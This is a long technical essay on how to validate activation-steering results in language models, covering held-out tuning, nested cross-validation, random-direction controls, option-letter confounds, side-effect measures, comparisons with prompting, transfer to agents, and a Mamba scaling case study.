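*When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026) describes a split of this kind for additive steering of a model that writes peer reviews. The researchers computed the steering vector from 5,000 papers, chose the layers and strength using 100 other paper-review pairs, and kept the evaluation papers out of both sets. They compared six ranges of layers at one strength, then eight strengths at the chosen layer. They therefore tested 14 settings instead of the 48 in a full grid, although 100 pairs is still a small number for distinguishing between similar strengths.

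The tuning set doesn't have to come from the benchmark. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) tuned two steering strengths on 30 synthetic conflicts between system and user instructions, such as one asking for capitals and the other for lower case. Neither test benchmark contained these examples, so the strengths could not have been tuned to the benchmarks. However, 30 examples may be too few to choose good strengths.

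Reusing data between steps can also spoil the choice of layer. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) chose layers by how well probes worked on held-out data, but describes this criterion as weak because the probes separated their training examples perfectly at every layer.

### Nested cross-validation

When there is too little data for three useful parts, nested cross-validation lets every item serve in both tuning and testing, but never in both at once:

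1. Divide the data into, say, five parts and set one aside.
2. Use only the other four to find the subspace and to choose the layer and factor by ordinary cross-validation.
3. Score the chosen setting once on the part set aside.
4. Repeat with each of the other parts set aside, and average the five scores.

In Varma and Simon's experiments, this nearly removed the bias, but every choice must be made inside step 2. They point out that selecting features on all the data beforehand can give error estimates close to zero on pure noise. Fitting a subspace to all the data and cross-validating only the factor would repeat that mistake.

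The five rounds may choose different factors, so the average score describes the whole procedure rather than any one factor. The factor to use comes from running the selection again on all the data. It may be stronger than the earlier ones, because the subspace is now computed from more examples. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) found that vectors built from more examples worked best at higher strengths, although it shows this for only one persona, a vegan.

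Nested cross-validation repeats the search many times, so Tsamardinos and colleagues propose a correction that takes less computation and needs only a table with the score of every setting on every item. It draws items at random with replacement, finds the best setting on that sample, and scores it on the roughly 37% of items left out. The average over a few hundred samples estimates how well the selected setting performs on unseen items. For steering, this would take no further model runs. It corrects only for choices among the settings in the table, so the subspaces still have to come from other data.

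### Fewer and milder factors

Another way to limit the bias is to make some choices once and reuse them across datasets. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found that the best layer was nearly the same for many behaviours, so they used one layer per model for all 40 datasets. *AmbiSteer* (2026), which steers vision-language models, chose its layers by their average effect over all models and datasets, then tuned only the strength for each condition. Averaging before choosing makes each comparison less noisy, but it can miss a layer that is unusually good for one model.

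When a method does need many factors, it can shrink them towards 1:

s' = 1 + w(s − 1)

where s is the factor that did best and w is between 0 and 1. A common statistical choice is w = τ²/(τ² + σ²), where τ² measures how far the true best factors lie from 1 and σ² measures the noise in choosing them. If the two are equal, w is 0.5, so a factor of 1.8 becomes 1.4 and a factor of 0.6 becomes 0.8. One can estimate σ² from how much the chosen factor varies when the selection is repeated on resampled data. For small changes, shrinking also reduces the damage more than the effect. The L1 penalty in activation scaling has a similar purpose.

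For a single factor, a simpler method is the one-standard-error rule, which picks the mildest factor whose score is within one standard error of the best. In the hypothetical sweep below, s = 2 has the highest accuracy, but the rule picks s = 1.5.

| Factor s | Accuracy | Gap to the best | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 1.25 | 61.2% | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 1.5 | 62.1% | 0.5 | 0.6 |
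| 2 | 62.6% | 0 | – |
| 3 | 61.0% | 1.6 | 0.9 |

The standard error here is for the difference in accuracy between two factors tested on the same items. A single accuracy of 62% on 1,000 items has a standard error of 1.5 points, but much of that error is common to both factors and cancels in the difference. The rule can also leave the model unsteered because s = 1 is among the candidates, which the LocUS search could not do.

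### Does the same subspace come back?

Repeating the whole selection on resampled data shows whether a chosen subspace depends on a few particular examples. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, did this for circuits, which are sets of connections between model components that together produce a behaviour. They drew 100 resampled datasets for each of three simple language tasks, ran the search on each, and measured the overlap between every two resulting circuits:

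overlap = (connections in both) / (connections in either)

The average overlap across GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B was 0.561. Two sets of ten that share seven members have an overlap of 0.54, so roughly three in ten connections changed from one sample to another. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a standard of at least 0.8, averaged over 100 or more resamples, which is about nine shared members out of ten.

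Much of the instability begins with the causal scores. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of a connection had a standard deviation across inputs of about half its average. When attribution patching was used to estimate the effect, the standard deviation often exceeded the average. The choice of method also mattered. On one task, changing both how the search combined scores and how it patched activations produced a circuit with an overlap of only 0.086 with a typical circuit. *Certified Circuits* (2026) aims to guarantee that a circuit stays the same under limited changes to the dataset.

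These figures are for connections, not for subspaces that someone plans to scale, but the test carries over. For heads or neurons, the overlap formula works unchanged. For fitted subspaces of k dimensions, one can use

overlap = ‖U₁ᵀU₂‖² / k

where the columns of U₁ and U₂ are perpendicular directions of length 1, and ‖ ‖² means the sum of the squared entries. It is 1 for identical subspaces and averages k/n for random ones in n dimensions, or about 0.001 for four directions among 4,096.

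Low overlap weakens any claim about where the model represents the behaviour. It isn't always a problem for steering, because any subspace that works on test data is good enough.

### Contrastive Covariance Subspaces

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of partial protection. Its method adds a steering vector restricted to a fitted subspace. The restriction is meant to remove topic and style, which a difference between averages often picks up along with the target concept.

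The method, CCS, collects activations for the target concept and several others, and measures each from μ, the average of all the concepts' means. Let S be the average of (h − μ)(h − μ)ᵀ over the target's activations, and let N be the average of the same matrix over the other concepts. CCS computes

A = S − rN

and takes the k eigenvectors of A with the largest eigenvalues. Along these directions, the target's activations lie far from μ and the other concepts' activations lie close to it. The weight r sets how strongly CCS avoids directions that other concepts use. The steering vector is the projection of the target's mean, measured from μ, onto this subspace.

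To test the idea, Xenos and colleagues built training sets in which about 90% of the examples came from one group of topics. CCS's score fell by 12%, compared with 46% for a version without the subspace. In the main comparison, CCS beat six other steering methods in all 12 combinations of three models and four benchmarks. On AxBench, which tests steering towards many different concepts, it scored 48–70% higher than the best of the six. When human raters compared its responses with those of an alternative, they preferred CCS on 58–67% of instructions, depending on the alternative.

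CCS has three settings to choose for each concept: the rank k, the weight r and the strength. Three rounds of cross-validation each select a pair of values for k and r, and CCS uses the most common choice. The strength is the one with the highest score and, according to the paper, is "not itself cross-validated". Voting should make the choice of k and r more stable, but it uses the evaluation prompts, so it doesn't provide a separate test of the result.

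AxBench has only ten prompts per concept, and CCS tries 11 strengths on them. Averaging over 50 concepts reduces random error but not the bias, because each of the 50 scores is the best of 11. The other steering methods choose their strengths in the same way, so this part of the bias affects them too. But CCS also selects from more settings than they do, and its chosen values on AxBench include six ranks and 14 weights. The table shows how much this matters on Gemma-2-9B, with scores from 0 to 2.

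| Method | Tuned for each concept | AxBench score |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | Nothing | 0.17 |
| Difference in means | Strength | 0.48 |
| PCA | Strength and rank | 0.53 |
| CCS, k = 32 and r = 1 | Strength | 0.70 |
| CCS, k = 32 | Strength and weight | 0.82 |
| CCS | Strength, rank and weight | 0.84 |
| Instruction in the prompt | Nothing | 1.03 |

With k and r fixed, CCS's lead over PCA falls from 0.31 to 0.17. The 0.14 drop is some mixture of real benefit from tuning and selection bias, and these results don't show how much comes from each. The remaining lead is good evidence for CCS, because PCA had more settings to choose from than this version of CCS.

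The claim that CCS wins all 12 comparisons is less well supported. With both values fixed, CCS wins 10 and loses on two of the three personality tests. On one of those two, with Llama-3.1-8B, the fully tuned version leads by only 0.2 points out of 100 (83.1 against 82.9). A lead that small could easily come from the extra tuning choices.

The selected subspaces also vary with the tuning data. Xenos and colleagues tuned for truthfulness on two halves of the data separately and got ranks of 16 and 32 for Llama, 8 and 32 for Qwen, and 4 and 8 for Gemma. Fixing the rank at 32 barely changed the scores, so different ranks seem to work about equally well. The chosen rank is therefore weak evidence of how many dimensions truthfulness occupies.

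### New inputs and prompt formats

Testing on a random held-out split helps catch scaling factors that fit the tuning prompts only by chance, but the held-out prompts are still of the same kind. A factor can work on them and fail when users phrase things differently, as the factors in activation scaling did on a new template.

Tan and colleagues provided much of the early evidence on this for additive steering. They tested Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about traits and opinions. They used 40% of each set for building a vector, 10% for tuning and 50% for testing. For each question, they added the vector at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the logit difference between the two answers. A positive slope means the vector works as intended.

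In several datasets, the slope was negative for almost half of the questions, so steering pushed the model the wrong way on those questions. An average can hide this, because if the slope is 3 on half of the questions and −1 on the rest, the average is still positive, at 1. Part of the variation depended on whether the desired answer was labelled A or B, or was "Yes" or "No", even though Tan and colleagues had balanced these labels in the training data.

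They then added instructions to the system or user prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Steering usually still worked well on the datasets where it had worked well under the original prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, but it was weaker on average. Vectors also tended to transfer better between prompts when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both. This is inconvenient because people usually want to steer a model towards something it doesn't already do.

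Later work finds similar limits. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 vectors built from prompts that asked for a certain style, and found that they lost much of their effect when the model was summarising text or writing emails. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* tried to steer models to state in their reasoning that a hint in the prompt had influenced them. This worked reliably only in the largest of three models, Gemma-3 12B, where the rate of such statements rose by 0.26 on MMLU but by only 0.10 and 0.07 on two harder benchmarks. The size of the effect depended more on the dataset the model was steered on than on the dataset used to build the vector.

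Raising the steering strength is a poor fix for prompts on which steering has little effect. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), about a quarter of prompts barely responded at standard strengths. A strength of 8 changed the logits on nearly all prompts but often made the text incoherent or off-topic.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) identifies two predictors of a vector's reliability in the activations used to build it: how closely the difference within each pair of examples points along the average difference, and how well the positive and negative examples separate. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that simple measures of separation correlate with steering success across model families, even after controlling for the main confounding factors. *Sweep Less,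 Steer More* (2026) proposes using this kind of geometry to shorten the search for settings, which would also leave fewer chances to overfit.

Bas and Novak found no such relationship across 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B (a correlation of −0.05). The disagreement may arise because they measured the size of the difference between positive and negative examples, whereas a measure of separation also accounts for the spread within each group. For example, a gap of 2 separates the groups clearly if each has a standard deviation of 0.5, but hardly at all if each has a standard deviation of 10.

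Such measures can help discard weak candidates, but they come from the fitting data and don't measure a factor's effect on a different kind of prompt. A more direct check is to keep one or more whole prompt formats out of both fitting and tuning, then report the scores on them separately. With scaling, recording dᵀh on those prompts is also useful, because a factor will push the activations the wrong way if this component has changed sign.

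## Testing whether the steering works and what else it changes

If a scaling factor raises the target score on prompts that weren't used to choose it, the rise is unlikely to be luck. But it could still come from disturbing the activations in general, or from making the model pick one option letter more often. The steering may also have damaged something the score doesn't measure, and a one-line instruction in the prompt might have worked just as well.

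### Controls of equal size

A large enough change to the activations alters what a model writes, whatever its direction. To show that a particular subspace matters, researchers compare it with other subspaces while keeping the size of the change the same. In additive steering, they can simply add a random vector of the same length. In scaling, using the same factor isn't enough, because a random subspace usually contains much less of the activation than the chosen one, so scaling it produces a smaller change.

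Take an activation with 4,096 dimensions and a direction that accounts for 1% of its squared length. Doubling that component moves the activation by 10% of its length. A random direction accounts for 1/4,096 of the squared length on average, so doubling it moves the activation by only about 1.6%. Almost any subspace would look effective next to that. A fair control stretches the random change to the right length at every token:

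h' = h + ‖(s − 1)Ph‖ × Rh/‖Rh‖

where R is the projection onto the random subspace and s is above 1. For s below 1, the control subtracts the last term instead.

| Control, at equal size of change | False conclusion it rules out |
|---|---|
| Several random subspaces | This subspace matters, when any change of this size would do the same |
| Directions perpendicular to the chosen one | The same, without any accidental overlap |
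| A subspace fitted after shuffling the labels | The labels mattered, when the fitting method finds influential directions anyway |
| The same procedure at other layers | This layer is special |
| One factor applied to the whole activation | This part matters, when the model only responds to the activation's overall size |

In the example, multiplying the whole activation by 1.1 gives the matching change for the last row. The perpendicular control adds little to the random one, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are already almost perpendicular. Their cosine similarity is typically about 0.016 in absolute value.

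A random direction is also a weak baseline. Shafran and Geva found that the output responds far more to difference-in-means directions than to random ones, regardless of whether the response is the intended one. The shuffled-label control is stricter. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) split their training examples into two random groups and subtracted one group's average activation from the other's, so the control direction comes from real activations but carries no information about the concept.

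Controls need to cover the whole range of steering strengths, because a broken model can look like a steered one. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found directions that predicted five small models' answers to two-option questions before the models began reasoning. They added each direction during the reasoning to see whether the answer changed. For each control example, they drew a new perpendicular direction of the same length. At high strengths, these control directions reversed close to half of the answers. A model that can no longer follow the question guesses, which reverses the answer half the time when the two options are balanced.

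The real direction outperformed the control in every combination of model and task, so the effect was specific to that direction. Without the control, a flip rate of 45% would not be evidence of steering. Cox and colleagues also found that more responses lacked a readable answer as the steering strength increased. A flip rate that leaves these responses out describes only those with readable answers, so a paper should also report how many were left out.

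### The Confidence Manifold experiment

Cho and colleagues tested whether their correctness direction affects how often a model gives false answers, using random and perpendicular directions as controls. They fitted the direction on 200 TruthfulQA questions and steered the model on the other 617 by adding the vector to one layer's activations at every token. At the highest strength, ±5, the added vector was a quarter as long as a typical activation.

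In Qwen2-7B, the unsteered error rate was 56%. It rose to 61% at −5 and fell to 52% at +5, a difference of 9.1 points. The same test on five more models gave these results, where a positive number means fewer errors at +5 than at −5.

| Model | Learned direction | Random | Perpendicular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | +9.1 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | +9.1 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | +10.0 | +2.1 | +3.2 |
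| Llama-3.2-3B | +5.3 | −1.9 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +4.4 | +1.6 | +0.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | +2.8 | −3.1 | −4.5 |

Cho and colleagues subtract the effect of the random perpendicular direction from that of the learned direction and conclude that the learned direction has a specific effect in all six models, including Gemma (2.8 − (−4.5) = 7.3 points). This subtraction is a mistake because the sign of a random direction is arbitrary. Reversing the perpendicular vector would have changed Gemma's −4.5 to +4.5 and the difference to −1.7. They should have compared the sizes of the two effects, ignoring sign. The learned direction's effect is larger in five models and smaller in Gemma.

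The two controls are also almost identical, because the perpendicular vector is the random vector minus its tiny overlap with the learned direction. Their results still differ by 1.4 points in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama-3.1-8B, which gives a rough idea of the noise. Nineteen separate random directions would be a much better control, since a useless direction would then have only a 1 in 20 chance of scoring higher than all of them.

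The 9.1-point swing also overstates the benefit to a user, because more than half of it comes from making the model worse at −5. The improvement over the unsteered model is about 4 points, or 25 of the 617 questions.

The scoring is also crude, because a response counted as correct if it shared more words with the dataset's correct answers than with its incorrect ones. A response can share nearly every word with a false answer and still contradict it by adding "not", so steering could change the score by changing the phrasing. The experiment is decent evidence that the direction influences answers in most of these models, but weaker evidence that it makes those answers more truthful.

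### Does steering move the content or the option letter?

A direction can also score well on a multiple-choice test because it represents the position of the desired answer, and a comparison with random directions won't reveal this. If the examples used to fit the direction always list the desired answer as option C, the direction may represent "choose C". It will then score well on any test that keeps the desired answer in the same place.

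In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this by keeping the steering fixed while relabelling the options. They used NormBank, a dataset that classes behaviour in a given setting as taboo, normal or expected. They labelled taboo A, normal B and expected C, and fitted additive vectors that each push from one class towards another. Then they steered four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on new items, using all six ways of assigning the classes to the letters.

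Suppose a vector pushes from taboo towards expected, and the test now lists expected as A. The vector should favour A if it encodes the content, but still favour C if it encodes the label. The table shows both effects, measured as the change in the target option's log-likelihood minus the change in the starting option's. Each figure is an average over models and vectors, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of equal length.

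| A | B | C | Effect on the original letters | Effect on the content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| taboo | normal | expected | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| expected | taboo | normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal | expected | taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| normal | taboo | expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo | expected | normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| expected | normal | taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

The first row shows the usual test. Its result looks very strong, since a value of 4.63 means that the target letter's probability relative to the starting letter's rose about a hundredfold. After relabelling, most of the effect stays with the letters rather than the classes. In two rows, steering pushes the model away from the intended class.

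A larger version of the test also reordered the rows and renamed the options X, Y and Z or 1, 2 and 3, for 108 conditions in total. In all four models, the effect followed an option's place in the list of names (C, Z or 3) more than its row on the page. In Qwen, unlike in the other three, the content effect was larger than the label effect.

Gao and colleagues then looked for the source of the label effect. With vectors of equal length at every depth, the effect was weak halfway through the models and strongest three quarters of the way through. When they fitted the vectors at the end of the scenario, before the model had read the options, the effect fell from 0.218 to 0.004 on a probability scale. They also used gradients to find the few directions that most affect the scores of the option letters. The part of the vector along these directions had 15.4% of its squared length but produced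 96.3% of the label effect, while the rest of the vector produced 1.0%.

A search for subspaces by causal effect will favour these directions if it ranks candidates by the logit of one option letter minus another. Removing them afterwards did not increase the content effect, so the problem has to be addressed earlier. Cox and colleagues randomised which answer was A and which was B in every example, then fitted their directions to the meaning of the answer.

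The problem doesn't occur on every dataset. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the label effect was again stronger on average, though not for Qwen. On Social Chemistry 101, which rates actions as bad, OK or good, the content effect was stronger under all five relabellings. The test takes little effort and works for scaling without any changes, so it makes sense to run it instead of guessing which effect is stronger.

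Even after relabelling, the model is still choosing from a list. Gao and colleagues also used published steering vectors for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy to compare multiple-choice scores with free responses from Llama-2-7B and 13B. The refusal vector greatly raised the multiple-choice score but did not increase refusals in free text. The sycophancy vector failed on the multiple-choice test but made free responses clearly more sycophantic. The steering strengths differed between the two tests, which may explain part of the mismatch, but a claim about what a model writes still needs to be tested on free text.

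### Measuring side effects

No single measure covers everything that steering can damage, so it helps to know where each one is blind.

| Measure | What it misses |
|---|---|
| Perplexity on existing text | Whether the model's own writing has degenerated |
| Knowledge tests such as MMLU | Problems in long answers, and losses confined to a few subjects |
| KL divergence on unrelated text | Whether a change is for the better, and rare large changes hidden by the average |
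| Refusals of harmful and harmless requests | Harm outside the tested categories |
| Reading long outputs | Rare failures and small drops in accuracy |

If the original model wrote the text, the average KL divergence of the steered model from the original equals the average rise in the logarithm of perplexity. The two can differ on text that people wrote, where perplexity can even fall while the model's predictions change a lot. KL divergence is therefore the better test of whether steering leaves unrelated behaviour alone. The average needs to be reported with another figure, such as the 99th percentile, because an average of 0.01 could mean 0.01 on every token or 1 on one token in a hundred.

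Perplexity is more useful for finding the strength at which general damage begins. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that fluency remained good at the best steering strengths, around 0.4 to 0.6, and worsened markedly only at 0.8 and above. The paper also shows that a single average over knowledge tests can mislead. Its steering suppresses the content of an argument so that the model attends to the form, and accuracy fell sharply on factual subjects but often not on formal logic.

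Knowledge tests also need enough questions to detect small losses. If steering changes the correctness of 5% of the answers, the standard error of the change in accuracy on 500 questions is √(0.05/500), or one percentage point. A test of that size could easily miss a real loss of one point, so a result of "no significant drop" doesn't rule one out.

SteerScope, a benchmark by Yang and colleagues, has the broadest set of side-effect measures so far. Its eleven measures cover relevance, fluency, knowledge, language understanding, maths, instruction following, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, unsafe answers to harmful requests and refusals of harmless ones. SteerScope rescales the loss on each measure to between 0 and 1, then averages all eleven. The separate figures matter more than this average, because an average loss of 0.09 could mean that every measure worsened a little or that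 one collapsed completely, and a gain on one measure can cancel a loss on another.

Side effects can also be larger on untested inputs. Yang and colleagues steered Gemma-2-2B in English, then with the same settings in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. With ordinary difference-in-means steering, the target concept increased by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 2 both in English and in the other languages, but the loss of fluency rose from 0.26 in English to 0.58 in the others. Measuring only the target concept would have missed this. For 11 of the 13 methods compared, relevance to the instruction also fell more in the other languages than in English.

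Reading the outputs catches failures that all the automatic measures can miss. In one case from Cox and colleagues, steering changed the model's answer to a sports question, and the model justified the new answer by saying "Lionel Messi is a basketball player". That sentence is false, but it is fluent and relevant, and the new answer follows from it. In other cases, the model stated true premises but drew a conclusion that didn't follow. At higher steering strengths, false premises and invalid conclusions appeared together more often.

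Outputs should be long enough to reveal gradual breakdowns, such as the repetition that Herbster and colleagues found in long conversations. Even if a reader finds no faults in 50 responses, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%.

### Prompting and fine-tuning

A prompt is easy to write, so steering has to offer something that prompting doesn't. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts, using Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each method had to make the model include a concept in its answers to unrelated instructions. A language model scored each response from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero. For the steering methods, five of the ten instructions per concept were used to choose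 the steering strength and the other five to measure the result. The scores are averages over two layers per model.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT (low-rank fine-tuning of activations) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (one trained direction) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference in means | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| SAE feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |
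| Linear probe | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Prompting improved much more with the larger model, but steering did not, presumably because larger models follow instructions better. If that trend continues, prompting is even harder to beat in the leading models than in the small ones that most papers use.

Later work has closed part of the gap. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used labelled data to select and describe SAE features, which brought their score close to LoRA's. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains a model of how a prompt changes the activations, with a separate strength for each token. It compares favourably with prompting on AxBench, but prompting is better on IFEval, where the instructions are more complex.

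SteerScope then tested the all-layer version of that method, A-PSR, on its eleven measures of side effects. A-PSR beat prompting on AxBench's own score, but its average loss on the side-effect measures was 0.11 for the smaller Gemma model and 0.12 for the larger one. Among the 23 methods Yang and colleagues tested, every form of activation steering that expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting also had more side effects.

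AUSteer, from Feng and colleagues, is the only one of the 23 methods that scales activations. In the English part of the language comparison on Gemma-2-2B, it raised the overall score by less than 0.1 out of 2. This is a poor result, but the task is badly suited to scaling, because the activations for an instruction about cooking have little or no component of an unrelated concept to amplify. A fair test of scaling would try to strengthen or weaken a concept already present in the activations.

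How well additive steering works also depends on the type of target. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared targets at three levels of detail, from a general aim such as enthusiasm to an exact requirement such as using the word "hooray". On Gemma-2-9B, difference-in-means steering averaged 3.00 out of 4 on the general aims, about the same as a plain prompt (2.96). On the exact requirements, steering scored 0.09, close to the unsteered model's 0.07, while the prompt scored 3.12.

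Cui and Chen (2025), in *Painless Activation Steering*, also found that steering changes behaviour more reliably than it improves ability. Their method automatically builds steering vectors from questions that a model got right or wrong. On 15 multiple-choice tests of behaviour in three models, the best variants raised accuracy by an average of 10.1 points for social bias, 5.2 for moral judgement and 34.8 for the two tests they call alignment, TruthfulQA and sycophancy. On two science tests and a law-school admission test, only one of the three models improved consistently. These results are consistent with steering being able to change which of its existing tendencies a model follows but not to add knowledge it lacks.

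MMLU accuracy barely changed after steering for most tasks, but it dropped substantially after steering for TruthfulQA or sycophancy, the two tasks that account for the 34.8-point gain. A steering vector that favours one answer letter could produce both the gain and the drop, so checking how often the steered model picks each letter would help explain them.

Cui and Chen also show that adding steering to another method can improve results. Putting ten worked examples in the prompt was often as good as steering alone, but combining the two raised accuracy on the bias tests by about 3 points more than using the examples alone. On TruthfulQA, steering improved the score by 22 points and fine-tuning improved it by 9. Fine-tuning does slightly better in other comparisons. In *Abstract Activation Spaces*, Gemma-2-9B was tested on judging English arguments by their form, and it scored 98.3 after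 steering, 98.8 after fine-tuning, and 69.9 when prompted to reason step by step. The prompt is a weak comparison, however, because asking a model to reason step by step is different from telling it to ignore whether the conclusion is believable.

The evidence so far favours trying a prompt first. Steering makes most sense when someone needs to adjust the strength of an effect continuously, when a prompt has fallen short, or when a small gain on top of the prompt is worth having.

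### From chat to agents

Researchers usually choose a steering strength by testing it on single chat messages, but people increasingly run models as agents that use tools over many turns. The same strength may have a different effect on an agent, either because the agent needs a higher strength to show the same effect or because the largest effect that any strength can produce is lower. Pharmacologists call the first a difference in potency and the second a difference in efficacy.

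Suppose the effect of a dose x is Cx/(x + m), where C is the ceiling and m is the dose that gives half the ceiling. In chat, C is 90% and m is 5. One agent has the same ceiling but needs twice the dose for the same effect (m = 10), and another has a lower ceiling (C = 60%).

| Dose | Chat | Agent that needs a larger dose | Agent with a lower ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 30% | 30% |
| 20 | 72% | 60% | 48% |
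| 100 | 86% | 82% | 57% |

At a dose of 5, both agents show two thirds of the chat effect, so testing only at that dose can't distinguish them. Doubling the dose fully corrects the first agent, but no dose raises the second above 60%.

Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, measured whole curves of this kind for additive steering in six open models. Each curve had at least five random directions of equal length as controls. Some tests steered a behaviour up and others down. The agent tests used a standard tool-using setup with dummy tools. The table gives the fitted half-effect doses for the six curves that passed Pinto's checks.

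| Model and target | Chat | Agent | Agent dose as a share of chat dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, up | 4.8 | 5.9 | 121% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, up | 33.0 | 20.6 | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, down | 17.0 | 6.2 | 36% |
| OLMo-2-7B, down | 17.9 | 12.4 | 69% |
| Gemma-3-12B, up | 2,320 | 1,434 | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, up | 17.8 | 17.5 | 99% |

Four of the six models clearly needed less steering as agents than in chat, so a strength tuned in chat would be too high for the agent. Only Llama needed more, and that result is fragile because its confidence interval includes zero under a stricter rule for which doses to count.

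The simple ratio of agent effect to chat effect depended heavily on the dose. For Qwen2.5-7B steered up, the agent effect was ten times the chat effect at one dose and 0.84 times at another. All five curves in this part of the study crossed 1, so describing a model as amplifying or weakening steering in agents is not very informative without the dose.

The fitted ceilings were nearly the same in both settings, but Pinto does not conclude that agents can reach the same effect. When steering drives a behaviour down to zero, both curves end at zero regardless of how much there was to remove. The output may also break down before the curve reaches its ceiling. In one curve that Pinto excluded, the agent's response rose to 99.5% at a dose of 30 and fell to about zero at 43, because the text had become incoherent. The fitting program placed the half-effect dose at 37, beyond the collapse, which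 made it seem that the agent needed a much larger dose than the chat model. A simpler estimate, based on where the observed responses crossed one half, gave a shift in the opposite direction, and Pinto accepts neither figure.

How far a scaling factor moves an activation also depends on the activation's existing component along the steering direction. Pinto measured the cosine similarity with that direction in unsteered Llama at the last token of the prompt. It was −0.33 in chat and −0.18 in the agent setting, where the activations were also about 11% shorter. The same scaling factor would therefore push the agent activations less than half as far as the chat activations. Because the component is negative in both settings, amplifying it would also push away from the behaviour that the vector is meant to strengthen. Pinto tested neither consequence, but one can check both by recording the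 component, dᵀh, on some agent transcripts before setting the factor.

### A checklist for published claims

1. Did the researchers keep the test set out of every choice, including the layer and the prompt format? If they didn't, part of the gain may be luck.
2. Does the chosen subspace beat many random ones at the same size of change, and at every strength shown? Any disturbance might otherwise have worked.
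3. Do they measure the gain from the unsteered model? A swing between two opposite strengths counts harm in one direction as benefit in the other.
4. Does a multiple-choice result survive new letters and a new order? It may otherwise be a preference for a letter.
5. Does a claim about what the model writes rest on free responses, with unreadable ones counted and some long ones read? A rising score can accompany collapsing text.
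6. Which side effects did they measure, and how small a loss could each test detect? A short test can miss real damage.
7. Did a prompt and a small fine-tune get the same examples and the same effort in tuning? Steering can beat a careless prompt and lose to a good one.
8. Do they show the whole curve of strengths in the setting where people will use the model? A single dose cannot distinguish a weaker response from a lower ceiling.
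9. For scaling, do they report the sign and size of the component on the test prompts? The same factor can push different prompts in opposite directions.
10. If they claim that the model itself uses the subspace, did they also patch the whole activation? Successful steering is compatible with a pathway that the model normally leaves idle.

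## A complete example: scaling recurrent subspaces in Mamba

*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Mohan, Gupta and colleagues, ICML 2026) reports that scaling part of one layer's activations improves Mamba models on six benchmarks. The researchers follow most of the steps described so far. They choose a layer, measure the causal effect of small parts of its activations, and sweep the scaling factor. They also published enough numbers to check one step against another, and several of them conflict.

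### Mamba's state and its time step

The architecture comes from *Mamba* (2023), which proposed "selective" state-space models as an alternative to transformers. A Mamba layer has many channels, and each channel carries a few numbers forward from token to token. For one such number, h, the update at token t is

hₜ = e^(aΔₜ) hₜ₋₁ + Δₜbₜxₜ

and the number adds cₜhₜ to the channel's output. Here xₜ is the channel's input and a is a learned negative number. The layer computes the other three quantities from the current token: bₜ controls writing, cₜ controls reading, and Δₜ is the time step. A larger time step makes the old state fade faster and the current token write more strongly. With a = −1, a time step of 0.1 keeps 90% of the state from one token to the next, and a time step of 0.5 keeps 61%.

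Mamba's time step Δₜ varies with the input, but Mohan and colleagues claim in an appendix that it is fixed after training and that Mamba therefore cannot adapt its memory to the input. Training fixes the constant dt_proj.bias, which the layer adds to a quantity it computes from the token before turning the sum into a positive Δₜ. Mohan and colleagues' own formula for how much one token influences another uses a different time step for every token. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) also describes the decay factor in Mamba-2, a later version, as dependent on the input. The error matters because Mohan and colleagues blame dt_proj.bias for the problem that their steering is supposed to relieve.

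In a recurrent model, the effect of a scaling factor depends heavily on where you apply it. Suppose a token writes into an empty channel with a = −1 and Δ = 0.1, and b, c and x all equal 1. The table shows how much this token contributes to the output immediately and ten tokens later.

| What the hook multiplies by 5 | At once | Ten tokens later |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.10 | 0.037 |
| The time step, at every token | 0.50 | 0.003 |
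| The output, at every token | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| The state itself, after every update | 0.50 | about 1.8 million |

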